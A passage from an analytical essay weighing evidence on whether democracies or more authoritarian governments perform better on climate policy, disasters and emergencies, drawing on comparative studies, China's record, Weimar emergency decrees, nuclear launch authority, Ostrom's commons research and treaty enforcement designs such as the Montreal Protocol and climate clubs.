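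When citizens can't complain, even a well-meaning leader may not learn about the problems he needs to fix. Lazar and Wallace describe how some Chinese officials have switched off air-pollution monitors when readings rose, or placed them where the air was clean, so that the central government believed things were fine.

In *Against eco-authoritarianism and ecomodernism*, Horváth and Lovasz (2025) question a more basic assumption, that large government interventions can correct the unintended effects of countless small human actions. They call such hopes "fantasies of steering". This may go too far, since governments did phase out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But those chemicals came from a fairly small industry with substitutes on the way, whereas almost everything people do uses energy.

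Shahar's argument is persuasive against people who move straight from "democracy is failing" to "authoritarian rule would be better". Democracy's failure would be a reason to look for alternatives, but not yet a reason to believe in any particular one. The argument is weaker against someone who can cite an authoritarian government that gets results while giving its citizens little say. The usual example is China's rapid building of solar and wind power. Thea Riofrancos (2025), in *The Perils of Climate Alarmism*, accepts that progress but attributes it to specific features of China's institutions, not to authoritarianism itself. According to Wallace, she has in mind long-term state planning and administrative capacity, which may be hard to combine with elections every few years. A democracy that could combine them would have much of what eco-authoritarians admire about China without having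 to trust a ruler it couldn't remove.

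## Whether concentrated power has performed better in practice

Political scientists have compared the climate records of democracies and autocracies for more than two decades and have not found that autocracies do better. People who want stronger authority often point to China, a one-party state that has built more solar and wind power than any other country, but one country can't settle the question. The evidence that democracies cut emissions more is also weaker than many of democracy's defenders assume.

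### Why the comparison is hard

A policy output is a law or target that a government adopts, and a policy outcome is a change in the world, such as lower emissions. A parliament can vote to halve emissions by 2035 and then refuse to pay for inspectors. Outcomes can also improve without any policy. Russia's carbon dioxide emissions fell by more than a third in the 1990s because its economy collapsed, so the fall doesn't count as a success for climate policy or for the new Russian democracy.

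On average, adopting climate policies does seem to reduce emissions. Heidelberg University's *Ambitious Climate Policy Ensures Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2026) describes a study of policies in the 43 largest economies between 2000 and 2022. Countries with more and stricter policies cut their emissions most effectively. The researchers calculate that climate policies prevented 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2022, roughly what the European Union emits in a year. So a government that adopts many climate policies has probably done some good, but counting its laws doesn't measure how much.

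Differences in wealth make outcomes hard to compare. Most long-established democracies are rich, and rich people burn more fuel. The average person in Switzerland causes many times the emissions of the average person in Chad, but that is because Chadians are poor. Researchers therefore adjust for income, and often for things like oil production and the share of people living in cities, but they can't adjust for everything, and democracy itself may affect how fast a country grows.

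The comparison also depends on where researchers count emissions. If a German family buys a washing machine made in China, the emissions from making it appear in China's total. *Shifting environmental pollution abroad contributes to lower emissions in democracies* (Bernauer, Böhmelt and Henninger, 2025) compared 161 countries between 1990 and 2015 and found that democracies shift more pollution abroad in this way. Among the more democratic countries, those that shifted a lot of pollution abroad emitted about 1.75 tonnes less per person at home than those that shifted little. Among the less democratic countries, the difference was only about 0.75 tonnes. Most studies count emissions within a country's borders, so they probably make democracies look somewhat better than they are.

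Other errors may make autocracies look better than they are, because an autocrat can more easily punish a statistician who publishes bad news. In 2015 China raised its figures for coal use in some earlier years by as much as 17%. The government published the correction itself, so the old figures may have been careless rather than dishonest, but they still made China's performance look better than it was.

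### What the cross-country studies found

*Exploring the democracy-climate nexus* (Lindvall and Karlsson, 2024), the widest survey of this research, reviewed 72 articles and book chapters that had looked for correlations between democracy and climate performance. Democracies tend to adopt more climate laws and regulations than autocracies, but the evidence linking democracy to lower carbon dioxide emissions is weak. Economic growth, income distribution, the energy mix and corruption matter significantly more than the level of democracy. None of the studies provided evidence that autocracies perform better on climate policy.

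In *Does the Conceptualization and Measurement of Democracy Quality Matter*, Escher and Walter-Rogg (2018) found a similar gap between outputs and outcomes in 99 countries that were at least partly free. Countries with stronger political rights, such as free media and freedom of association, did better at ratifying climate treaties, reporting on time and paying their contributions. But Escher and Walter-Rogg found little sign that any of the democratic qualities they measured affected emissions. This isn't very surprising, since ratifying a treaty is much easier than closing a coal plant.

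Climate Change Leadership, Lindvall and Karlsson's group at Uppsala University, suggested in a summary of the review why democratic laws achieve so little. Countries often democratise while their economies are growing, and in fast-growing developing countries democracy seems to do little to limit the resulting emissions. People in very unequal countries tend to oppose climate policies because they expect to pay an unfair share, as many French drivers did in 2018. Corrupt democracies may announce ambitious policies but carry them out badly.

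A review of correlations has the same weaknesses as the studies in it, and the lack of evidence for an autocratic advantage doesn't rule one out. But eco-authoritarians need a large advantage to justify giving up elections, and one that large should have appeared somewhere in 72 studies.

### Corruption, elections and veto points

In *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change*, Povitkina (2018) studied 144 countries between 1970 and 2011. She used expert ratings to score each country from 0 to 10 on democracy and freedom from corruption. After adjusting for income, oil production and several other differences, she found that a country that scored one point higher on democracy emitted, on average, about 11% less carbon dioxide per person.

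This average combines very different results for clean and corrupt countries. Povitkina's estimates imply that in a country with a perfect score on corruption, an extra point of democracy is associated with about 16% lower emissions. At a score of 6, roughly Slovakia's level, the figure is about 6%. She found no significant link among more corrupt countries, which made up about two thirds of the sample. By her estimates, a corrupt democracy like Jamaica does no better than a corrupt autocracy like Azerbaijan.

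Povitkina also found that less corrupt autocracies did not emit less than more corrupt ones, which weakens the case for an honest dictatorship. Few autocracies have clean governments, though, so this finding probably depends on a small number of countries. In addition, 78% of the variation in Povitkina's data was between countries rather than within them over time, and countries such as Austria and Azerbaijan differ in many ways that no set of adjustments can capture.

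"Democracy" also combines several things that may work against each other. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and Everything in Between*, von Stein (2020) separated clean elections, civil liberties, and political constraints (veto points). In her main results for greenhouse gases, which cover 157 countries, countries with cleaner elections had higher emissions and those with stronger civil liberties had lower emissions. Political constraints had no clear link with the level of emissions.

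Von Stein argues that the effect of elections depends on what citizens want, which would explain the result for elections if many voters want cheap petrol. Civil liberties also seem to help whoever is already strong, including factory owners and their workers, who can organise and lobby too. Where manufacturing made up more of the economy, the link between civil liberties and lower emissions weakened and could even reverse.

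Von Stein's findings on constraints matter for the mildest of the three remedies, which keeps elections but removes some vetoes. She expected constraints to slow both good and bad environmental change. In her appendix, she reports smaller changes in greenhouse gases and nitrogen oxides where constraints were stronger, but no clear effect on sulphur dioxide or energy use, and the opposite result for protected land. She calls this limited evidence. Countries with fewer vetoes do not have noticeably lower emissions, which suggests that vetoes are not the main obstacle to climate policy. However, her three measures are highly correlated, so it is hard to be sure which one accounts for the results, although she ran several checks for this problem.

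In *Unpacking democracy*, Selseng, Linnerud and Holden (2022) divided democracy up differently and found even less effect. They tested its electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian qualities in 127 countries between 1992 and 2014. With one exception, which concerned inequality, none had a significant effect on emissions per person. They conclude that strengthening democracy involves no trade-off with fighting climate change. That is slightly too strong, because failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none, but their results don't support weakening democracy for the climate's sake.

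### What happens when power becomes more concentrated

Comparing a country with its own past avoids some of these difficulties. In *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025) studied 160 countries between 1991 and 2022, including many where elections and freedoms had substantially worsened. They estimated what climate policy and emissions in those countries would have been without the decline. They had expected that backsliding might do damage, but found no clear effect on either.

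This null result counts against both sides, since neither democracy's defenders nor eco-authoritarians can show that weakening democracy has so far changed emissions in the way they predict. Governments that weaken democracy rarely do so for the climate, so the study doesn't test what a committed green autocrat would achieve. Bernauer and Böhmelt also point out that they counted the adoption of new policies but not the dismantling of old ones, so the United States could have repealed its limits on greenhouse gases without changing its score on this measure.

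Some evidence suggests that even autocracies do better when they share a little power. *The Effects of Democratic and Nondemocratic Institutions on CO2 Emissions* finds that autocracies with more local and regional democracy have lower emissions in the long term, though military influence limits this effect. This may be because local officials who answer to residents have more reason to deal with a dirty power station. However, autocracies that allow local elections may differ in other ways the study did not account for.

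### China's clean energy and its coal

China's record is the strongest evidence for concentrated power, and anyone who rejects eco-authoritarianism has to explain it. The political scientist Bruce Gilley set out the original thesis in *Authoritarian Environmentalism and China's Response to Climate Change* (2012). He described authoritarian environmentalism as a model that puts authority in a few executive agencies and limits public participation, which lets the government adopt policies quickly. But he thought the model was better at producing policies than at achieving results.

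China's first big climate target supports him. In 2009 the government promised to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45% from their 2005 level by 2020. The state planning agency based this target on scientific studies (Shen 2024, *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?*). China met it about three years early, but its economy grew so fast that total emissions still rose by well over half.

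The record since then is more impressive. In 2024 China installed about 277 gigawatts of solar power, more than the United States had ever installed, and about 80 gigawatts of wind. It also reached its 2030 goal for wind and solar capacity six years early. Electric vehicles made up a record 67% of China's passenger car market in September 2026, according to Goodlede's *China's quarterly CO2 emissions fall 3% in largest drop since Covid*, a summary of an analysis for Carbon Brief. Chinese sales figures usually count plug-in hybrids as electric, but few large countries come close to this share.

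China's emissions have now begun to fall, partly for reasons unrelated to climate policy. They fell by 1% in the second quarter of 2026, when the crisis in the strait of Hormuz cut oil consumption (Myllyvirta, *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*, 2026). In the third quarter they fell by 3.1%, the largest drop since the pandemic (Myllyvirta, *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*, 2026). Coal use also fell this time, which is more encouraging because the oil crisis doesn't obviously explain it. But two quarters during an oil shock are not enough to show that China's emissions have peaked.

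The same government has kept building coal plants. Work started on nearly 95 gigawatts of new coal power in 2024, the most in any year since 2015. Officials say the plants will mainly back up wind and solar, and a plant that rarely runs emits little. But the owners will want to earn back what they spent, and provincial governments want the jobs and investment. Power in China is also less concentrated in practice than it appears from outside. Some of the earlier coal boom followed a 2014 decision to let provincial governments approve plants themselves, after which approvals soared.

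### What Beijing can't see

A central government also has to find out what its local officials are doing. Shen describes two ways to do this, which political scientists call police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, the government sends out its own inspectors. With fire alarms, it waits for residents, journalists or campaigners to complain. Fire alarms require few government resources, and democracies can rely on them more because people are less afraid to complain. An autocracy that frightens its critics has to send more inspectors.

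China's national carbon market depends on knowing how much each firm emits. In 2022 the environment ministry reported that some contractors who were supposed to check firms' figures had knowingly helped fabricate them or had barely looked at them. The carbon data therefore had problems, as did the air-pollution monitors that Lazar and Wallace describe. Carbon dioxide is also harder for residents to complain about than air pollution, since nobody can see or smell it.

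Inspection campaigns can work. In the first wave of central environmental inspections, officials penalised 29,000 businesses, imposed fines of about $224 million, detained 1,527 people and held more than 18,000 government and party leaders accountable. Shen says repeated surprise inspections have had a lasting effect on compliance with pollution rules, and suggests using them for carbon data. This is a strength of concentrated power, because few democracies could discipline so many officials so quickly. But inspections are an expensive way to find violations that local newspapers might have reported anyway, and they depend on the central government's continued interest.

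Pressure from above can also make local officials meet a target in absurd ways. In 2010, some local governments cut off electricity as the deadline for an energy-efficiency target approached. Anping county in Hebei province cut power to homes and a hospital. Factories elsewhere bought diesel generators to keep working, so some of the energy savings were fictitious. In 2021, several provinces again restricted power to factories to meet energy targets. A coal shortage, made worse by price controls, caused much of that year's wider power crisis, and the government ordered mines to produce more.

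### Concentrated power or industrial policy

China's leaders had nearly as much power in 2002 as in 2022, but they used it differently. According to Shen, they began to pay serious attention to the environment after the 2012 party congress. Before that, local leaders often sacrificed environmental goals for whatever would get them promoted. This resembles the earlier Australian example, in which Abbott had more power than Gillard but wanted different things. Concentrated power helped China's leaders carry out their priorities, which for years were growth and coal.

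Most of the tools behind the later success are available to democracies. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, which created much of the early demand that Chinese manufacturers later served. China then used guaranteed prices, cheap loans, tax breaks and public purchasing to build its own market. Private companies such as BYD, which makes electric cars and batteries, competed fiercely for it. Norway has gone further with electric cars. They have recently made up more than nine in ten new cars sold there, mostly because of tax exemptions its parliament approved. Norway is small and rich, so its example doesn't show that a large, poorer democracy could do the same.

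*Technocrats vs. tipping points* (Lavallee and Di Giusto, 2026) compares 28 countries that produce 70% of the world's carbon emissions. Its statistical analysis groups China with three democracies, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. All four have powerful bureaucracies, close ties between government and business, and weak channels for public participation. If this grouping is right, it supports Riofrancos's view that China's progress owes more to its particular institutions than to authoritarianism. But Lavallee and Di Giusto set out to explain why these four economies do less on climate than their wealth and technology would suggest. They blame the weak channels for public participation, which makes it doubtful that other countries should copy the East Asian model.

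Authoritarian rule probably contributed something to China's clean-energy expansion. Investors in Chinese solar factories had little reason to fear that an election would end support for their industry, whereas the US Congress passed large clean-energy subsidies in 2022 and cut many of them back in 2025. Local officials in China can also clear land for a wind farm or power line with less delay from courts and neighbours. Part of this speed comes from burdening people who have no effective way to object, and it also helps developers build coal plants.

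Shen gives the idea of an authoritarian advantage more credit than Lindvall and Karlsson's review does. She thinks autocracies that care about the climate and listen to scientists may be quicker to adopt good policies but have more trouble carrying them out. In her view, the final results depend more on a country's level of development. That seems a fair reading of China, but caring about the climate and listening to scientists are demanding conditions.

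### Emergency powers and deaths in natural disasters

Disasters should be a better test of concentrated power than slow climate policy, because quick decisions matter more when people are trapped under buildings. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries by how easily their constitutions let the executive declare an emergency and how much extra power it then gets. They expected these powers to save lives.

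Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, after allowing for the severity of each disaster, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. Basic human rights also suffered more in countries where it was easier to declare an emergency. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power, which distracts them from rescuing people.

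This is striking, but it doesn't establish that emergency powers cause deaths. Causation could run the other way if countries that have suffered terrible disasters write stronger powers into their constitutions. Something else could also cause both, such as a history of coups and weak government, which might leave a country with sweeping emergency powers and badly built hospitals. Adjusting for the severity of a disaster only partly solves this, because the quality of the buildings affects how many people a given earthquake kills. In 2010 an earthquake in Haiti killed at least 100,000 people. A much more powerful one in Chile the following month killed about 500, largely because Chile had enforced strict building rules under ordinary law for decades before the earthquake.

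The finding is still hard to reconcile with the claim that stronger emergency powers save many lives. If they did, other differences between countries would have to be large enough to hide the benefit. That is possible, but people who want to expand such powers should have to show it.

### Elite panic

Disaster researchers offer another reason why concentrating power may not help. Sociologists who have studied disasters since the 1950s have found that mass panic is rare. Most survivors help each other, and neighbours often carry out the first rescues. In 2008 the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess used the term "elite panic" for the danger that officials who expect the public to panic will withhold warnings or treat victims as a threat.

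New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is the standard example. Reporters and officials said that people sheltering in the Superdome were being murdered and raped, but most of these stories turned out to be false or unsupported. Three days into the disaster, the mayor ordered police to stop search and rescue and deal with looters, though thousands of people still needed help. A few days later, police officers shot six unarmed civilians on the Danziger Bridge, killing two.

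Some looting did take place in New Orleans, and officials had poor information after communications failed. Researchers who study elite panic tend to choose cases in which officials behaved badly, so nobody knows how common it is. But elite panic becomes more dangerous as power becomes more concentrated, because a false rumour does more harm when it reaches someone who can redirect the whole police force than when it reaches one frightened officer.

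The idea also applies to slower dangers. A government that delays news of an outbreak to prevent panic gives people less time to protect themselves. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness that resembled SARS. He died of Covid-19 the following month.

### Covid-19 deaths in democracies and autocracies

Early in the pandemic, autocracies seemed to be doing better because many reported few deaths, while Italy, Britain and the United States reported many. Official death counts depend on how many people a country tests and what its doctors are allowed to write on death certificates, so researchers prefer excess deaths, the number of deaths above the level expected from earlier years. The World Health Organization estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, compared with 5.4 million reported Covid deaths.

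In *Does "Data fudging" explain the autocratic advantage?*, the economist Eric Neumayer and the political scientist Thomas Plümper (2022) compared reported Covid deaths with excess deaths. They found evidence that autocracies undercounted more than democracies, and that this explains much of their apparent success. Russia, for example, reported around 300,000 Covid deaths for 2020 and 2021, but the World Health Organization estimated more than a million excess deaths. In *Association between democratic governance and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Vageesh Jain, Jonathan Clarke and Thomas Beaney (2022) found that excess mortality was lower in more democratic countries.

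Excess deaths aren't a perfect measure either. Many poor countries, including many autocracies, don't register every death, so researchers have to estimate the total from a model or leave the country out. Democracies undercount too, and a gap between excess and reported deaths can come from weak record-keeping as well as from a cover-up. The World Health Organization put India's excess deaths at about 4.7 million, roughly ten times its reported Covid deaths, and the Indian government rejected the estimate.

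Comparisons also depend on the period a study covers. Until late 2022 China kept deaths very low with lockdowns that few democracies would have tolerated, including one that confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people for about two months. Then it abruptly abandoned the policy, though shortly before the change only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in the two months after the change, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. A study that ends in 2021 would leave out these deaths and count China as a great success.

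China's lockdowns probably saved many lives, even after subtracting the deaths when they ended. But New Zealand and Taiwan also kept deaths very low for the first two years, and both had governments that voters could remove. They are islands, which helped a lot. Their success, together with the earlier finding that infections were fewer where people trusted each other, suggests that strict measures can work without an autocrat.

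### How emergency rule outlasted the emergency in Weimar Germany

The harm from emergency powers can extend beyond the emergency itself. Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take whatever measures were necessary, and suspend several basic rights, if public order was seriously endangered. As a check, parliament could demand that the president withdraw any measure. The first president, Friedrich Ebert, used Article 48 more than a hundred times, often against uprisings and economic collapse. Many historians think it helped the republic survive the crisis of 1923.

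Parliament's power to cancel emergency decrees failed as a check in July 1930. Parliament rejected the government's budget, so President Paul von Hindenburg imposed it by decree. When parliament voted to cancel the decree, he used a separate power to dissolve parliament, and the government issued a new version. In the next election, the Nazi party went from 12 seats to 107. Governments came to rely on decrees. In 1932, parliament passed only five laws, while the president issued about sixty emergency decrees.

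On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire at the parliament building, Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press. Adolf Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks. The government used the decree to arrest thousands of opponents before the next election, and it stayed in force until 1945.

Article 48 didn't destroy the republic by itself. From July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held a majority in parliament and would not support any democratic government, so ordinary lawmaking had broken down anyway. But years of rule by decree had accustomed officials and the public to governing without parliament, and the power was available when Hitler took office. Ebert's good use of it did not limit what later office-holders could do. The legal check was also weaker than it looked, because the president it was meant to restrain could dismiss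 the people who applied it.

### The president's authority to launch nuclear weapons

The American president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began partly as a restraint, but it has outlasted its original purpose. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, Harry Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be used without his express approval, and he later resisted giving the armed forces control over them. Concentrating the decision in one elected civilian meant that a general could not start a nuclear war on his own, although Dwight Eisenhower later authorised some commanders to use the weapons if they could not reach the president.

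Long-range missiles provided another reason. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner, so a president might have only a few minutes to respond before losing some of the country's missiles. No legislature could debate a response in that time. But the president can also order a nuclear strike when nobody has attacked. The secretary of defense has no legal veto, and the officers who receive the order check whether it came from the president, not whether it is wise. They could refuse an order they considered illegal, but they might have only minutes to decide.

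In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, argues that this arrangement is incompatible with democracy. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which forces leaders to persuade others before sending people to kill. In earlier wars, leaders also needed many soldiers to cooperate, and the soldiers could refuse. Nuclear weapons remove both restraints. Scarry therefore wants to eliminate the weapons, and rejects the idea that a faster form of consent could make them acceptable.

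Defenders of sole authority can reply that no president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and that an enemy who expects a slow response may be more tempted to attack. Both points have some force, but eight decades without nuclear war is weak evidence that the arrangement is safe, since a single failure could be catastrophic. In 1979 and 1980, American warning systems falsely reported large Soviet attacks. Officers recognised the errors in time, but short deadlines make such mistakes more dangerous.

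The need for speed also justifies less power than the president currently has. The president must decide quickly how to respond to incoming missiles, but not whether to launch a first strike that has been under consideration for days or weeks. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the secretary of defense to certify that an order to strike first is authentic and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. Members of Congress have gone further and repeatedly introduced bills to prohibit a first strike unless Congress has declared war. Either rule would leave the president free to retaliate immediately after an attack.

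## Cooperation between states without a central ruler

Nobody can give orders to all the states that emit greenhouse gases the way a president can give orders to a missile crew. The ten-state example shows that free riders need to face a penalty, but it could come from their neighbours instead of the world government that some people think is needed to stop states free riding on the climate.

### Shared resources without a state or an owner in charge

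Garrett Hardin saw two ways to save the herders' pasture, state control or division among private owners. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had done neither. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed jointly, some for centuries, with others that had failed.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and any neighbour could count the cows. In the Turkish port of Alanya, fishers used to fight over the best spots. From the 1970s they drew lots each September for a starting place, and each boat then moved one place along the coast every day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. Fishers would notice anyone already in their assigned spot, so enforcement took almost no effort.

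Ostrom found eight features that lasting arrangements tended to share. The three most relevant here are that users have a say in the rules, that the monitors are users themselves or answer to them, and that penalties start small and grow with repeated offences. Monitoring gives people reason to expect that others will keep a rule, which makes them more willing to keep it themselves. A small first penalty lets someone who cheated in a bad year stay in the group.

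Monitoring seems especially important. *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (Ostrom, 2009) describes a study of 178 groups that used forests in 12 countries. Regular monitoring by the group was more strongly linked to the condition of the forest than the group's social ties, its dependence on the forest or its formal organisation were. This is a correlation, and a group with a healthy forest may have more reason to monitor it.

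Hardin later conceded that he should have written about the tragedy of the *unmanaged* commons. The general claim that only a state or an owner can prevent overuse is false. But the villagers Ostrom studied lived under states that kept the peace and often recognised their right to make rules. They managed without a central authority over the pasture or the fishery, which is easier than cooperating as states must, with no comparable authority above them.

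### Many centres instead of one

Ostrom argued for polycentric governance of the climate in the same paper, which she wrote for the World Bank, and again in a 2010 journal article. In polycentric governance, many decision-making bodies at different levels act on one problem without a single head. Cole (2015) says in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* that the lack of progress in global talks led other scholars to take up the idea.

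Ostrom argues that the standard theory of collective action wrongly predicts that people won't cooperate unless an outside authority makes them. In field and laboratory studies, a surprising number of people cooperate without one. She adds that emission cuts often have local benefits. When American cities reduced fine-particle pollution by about a third in the 1980s and 1990s, the cleaner air added roughly a third of a year to average life expectancy. Trust is also easier to build in smaller units, and many governments trying different policies can learn from one another's mistakes.

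Large authorities can also make expensive mistakes. In the late 1980s, fishers in Newfoundland warned that the cod were close to collapse. The Canadian government trusted its own model, which was wrong, and had to close the fishery in 1992. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could sell credits for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. Buyers paid more than €4.7 billion for cuts that would have cost about €100 million, and some factories produced more of the gas to earn credits for destroying it.

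One objection is that the atmosphere is harder to manage than a fishery. Alanya's fishers could see each other's boats, talk every day and keep strangers out. No country can keep another out of the atmosphere, and most of the people who will suffer from today's emissions are children or not yet born. Nearly two hundred states also find it harder to agree than a hundred fishers, and in the Kunming experiments even groups of eleven failed most of the time.

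Ostrom accepts much of this. She writes that solutions for small shared resources are "obviously much easier to craft", and she doesn't deny the need for global policies. She also lists the problems of acting at many levels. Emissions may move to places with weaker rules, which economists call leakage. Policies may be inconsistent, some governments will free ride, and the consultants who certify emission cuts may be incompetent.

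In the ten-state example, suppose that each state's payment of 4 also gives its own people cleaner air worth 2. Its net cost falls from 3 to 1, so a much smaller penalty would persuade it to pay, but it still won't pay without one. If the cleaner air is worth 3.5, the state gains by paying whatever the others do, and no treaty is needed. Cheap solar panels have made many emission cuts worthwhile for a state acting alone, but making steel without coal mostly still costs a state more than it gains.

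Ostrom's own examples also suggest how small the effects of local efforts can be. An electricity company in Sacramento sent 35,000 customers statements that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and gave smiley faces to those who used little. Within six months these customers were using 2% less energy than those who got ordinary statements. That was a good result for such a cheap measure, but replacing a national climate policy would take a great many measures like it.

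*The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* claims at least six advantages of having many centres of decision-making, including competition and cooperation among decision makers. But it compares them with national governments that try to direct climate policy centrally, and the hardest free-riding problem is between nations. Within a country, the most valuable advantage seems to be that a city or state can carry on when the national government gives up. The national government can still restrict them, as the US Congress did in 2025 when it revoked California's permission to set stricter rules for cars than the federal ones.

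### How the ozone treaty enforces itself

States have solved one global problem of this kind. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in fridges and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone protects people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Manufacturers disputed the science for years. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had settled the cause. The treaty at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments turned this into a ban.

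The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that countries joined and complied with the Montreal Protocol mainly because it restricted trade with non-members. The trade clause, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members starting in January 1990. Other rules covered exports and products that contained the chemicals, such as fridges. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer trading partners for these goods and so more reason to join.

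The threat was credible because members had a selfish reason to carry it out. Without the ban, production would have moved to non-members, whose factories would have undercut the members' own. According to Barrett, the threat worked without members ever having to impose the restrictions.

Under a 1990 amendment, rich countries also paid into a fund that covered poorer countries' costs of complying. They had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. China and India joined only after governments had agreed on the fund. Poorer countries had more time to comply, but their limits eventually became as strict as everyone else's. Substitutes for CFCs were also available, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to produce them, so the treaty gave these companies a new market to replace the one it closed.

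The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) measured a shortfall of 36.7 million tons of ozone over Antarctica at the worst point of 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. The loss was much worse in 2026, when the hole reached 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The US government's atmospheric agency, NOAA (2026), attributes the greater loss to weather and says that the long-term recovery is still on track. The size of the hole in any single year is therefore poor evidence of whether the treaty is working.

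States could check compliance with the CFC ban through air measurements rather than relying on trust alone. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising again for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery became public and the Chinese government cracked down. This looks a lot like the monitoring Ostrom described, although the measurements were taken from thousands of kilometres away.

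The Montreal Protocol also created a response risk. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but can trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Governments amended the treaty in 2016 to reduce those too. On balance, the treaty has helped the climate a great deal. Barrett cites a 2007 study that found it had already cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to.

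### Why the same design is harder for climate change

Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to get countries to join, get them to comply, and require large cuts in emissions. Meeting one of these requirements tends to make another harder to meet. If negotiators demand deeper cuts, fewer countries will join, and if they add penalties, countries will ask for easier targets.

The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, but this means little because countries could avoid strict limits. The United States never ratified the treaty, and China and India joined because it did not limit their emissions. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to one. It could also leave, as Canada did in 2011. Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30% above its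 target.

Trade law also operates without a world government, but it has worked better. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The WTO could not force the United States to comply, but it could allow the European Union to retaliate. The EU prepared tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election, and George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the EU's took effect. Trade disputes usually have an identifiable victim who gains by retaliating. Retaliation is less likely when a country emits too much, because the emissions harm everyone slightly and each victim would rather let someone else retaliate.

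Barrett gives other reasons why climate change is harder to address than ozone loss. Ozone loss harms every country, but moderate warming benefits some. Replacing CFCs cost little compared with the value of preventing cancers, and the comparison is less favourable for replacing fossil fuels. Trade limits are also harder to design. An inspector can check whether a fridge contains CFCs, but two identical steel beams may have caused very different emissions, depending on the source of the electricity used to make them.

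Since 2008, substitutes for coal power and petrol cars have become cheap in much of the world. But most oil companies do not make solar panels or batteries, so they have less to gain from the switch than CFC makers did.

Barrett proposes separate treaties for particular gases and industries, each with whatever means of enforcement suits it. He still supported this approach in January 2024, when he and his co-authors called for narrow, binding agreements modelled on the Montreal Protocol, according to Project Syndicate's *Scott Barrett* page. An aluminium treaty, for example, could ban trade in aluminium with non-members. Its members would need to agree on only one industry, but the treaty would not address emissions from cars.

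### How a climate club could work

Nordhaus proposes a broader solution, a club of countries that price carbon and put a tariff on imports from outsiders. He finds that without a penalty on outsiders, only tiny coalitions last. Two countries can gain by taking account of each other's damage and raising their carbon prices together. As more join, the agreed price rises further above what any member would choose alone, and leaving becomes more tempting. In his simplest model, ten identical countries end up in five pairs, with carbon prices at a fifth of the efficient level.

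A penalty changes this, but only if enough states impose it. Suppose some states in the ten-state example form a club. Each member pays its 4 and imposes a penalty of 0.5 on every state outside. An outsider that joins still bears a net cost of 3, but it avoids a penalty of 0.5 from each member. With six members, the penalties add up to 3, so the outsider is equally well off whether or not it joins. With seven, they add up to 3.5, so it gains by joining.

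| Members already in the club | What an outsider gets by staying out | What it gets by joining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 6 |

A small club falls apart for the same reason. In a club of five, each member receives 5 and pays 4, for a net gain of 1. A member that leaves still receives 4 from the others' payments and loses 2 in penalties, so it ends up with 2. Each departure gives the remaining members more reason to leave. But when all ten states belong, each gets 6, and a state that left would get only 4.5. The same rules can therefore produce a club of all ten or no club, depending on how many join at the start.

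A treaty can get past this threshold by taking effect only once seven states have signed. A state that signs then pays nothing if too few others sign, and the seventh state knows that its signature obliges all seven to pay. The Montreal Protocol had a similar clause, under which it took effect only after 11 countries that together used two thirds of the chemicals had joined. But the Kyoto Protocol had one too, and it didn't penalize countries that stayed out after it took effect.

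Unlike the states in the example, real states differ in size, so losing free access to the American market matters far more than losing access to New Zealand's. The example also ignores that penalties can hurt the states that impose them and that outsiders can retaliate. Finally, it holds the size of the task fixed. If each state had to pay 8 for a benefit of 2 to everyone, its net cost would be 6, and even nine members could impose a penalty of only 4.5. The club would fail however many states joined, unless the members raised the penalty.

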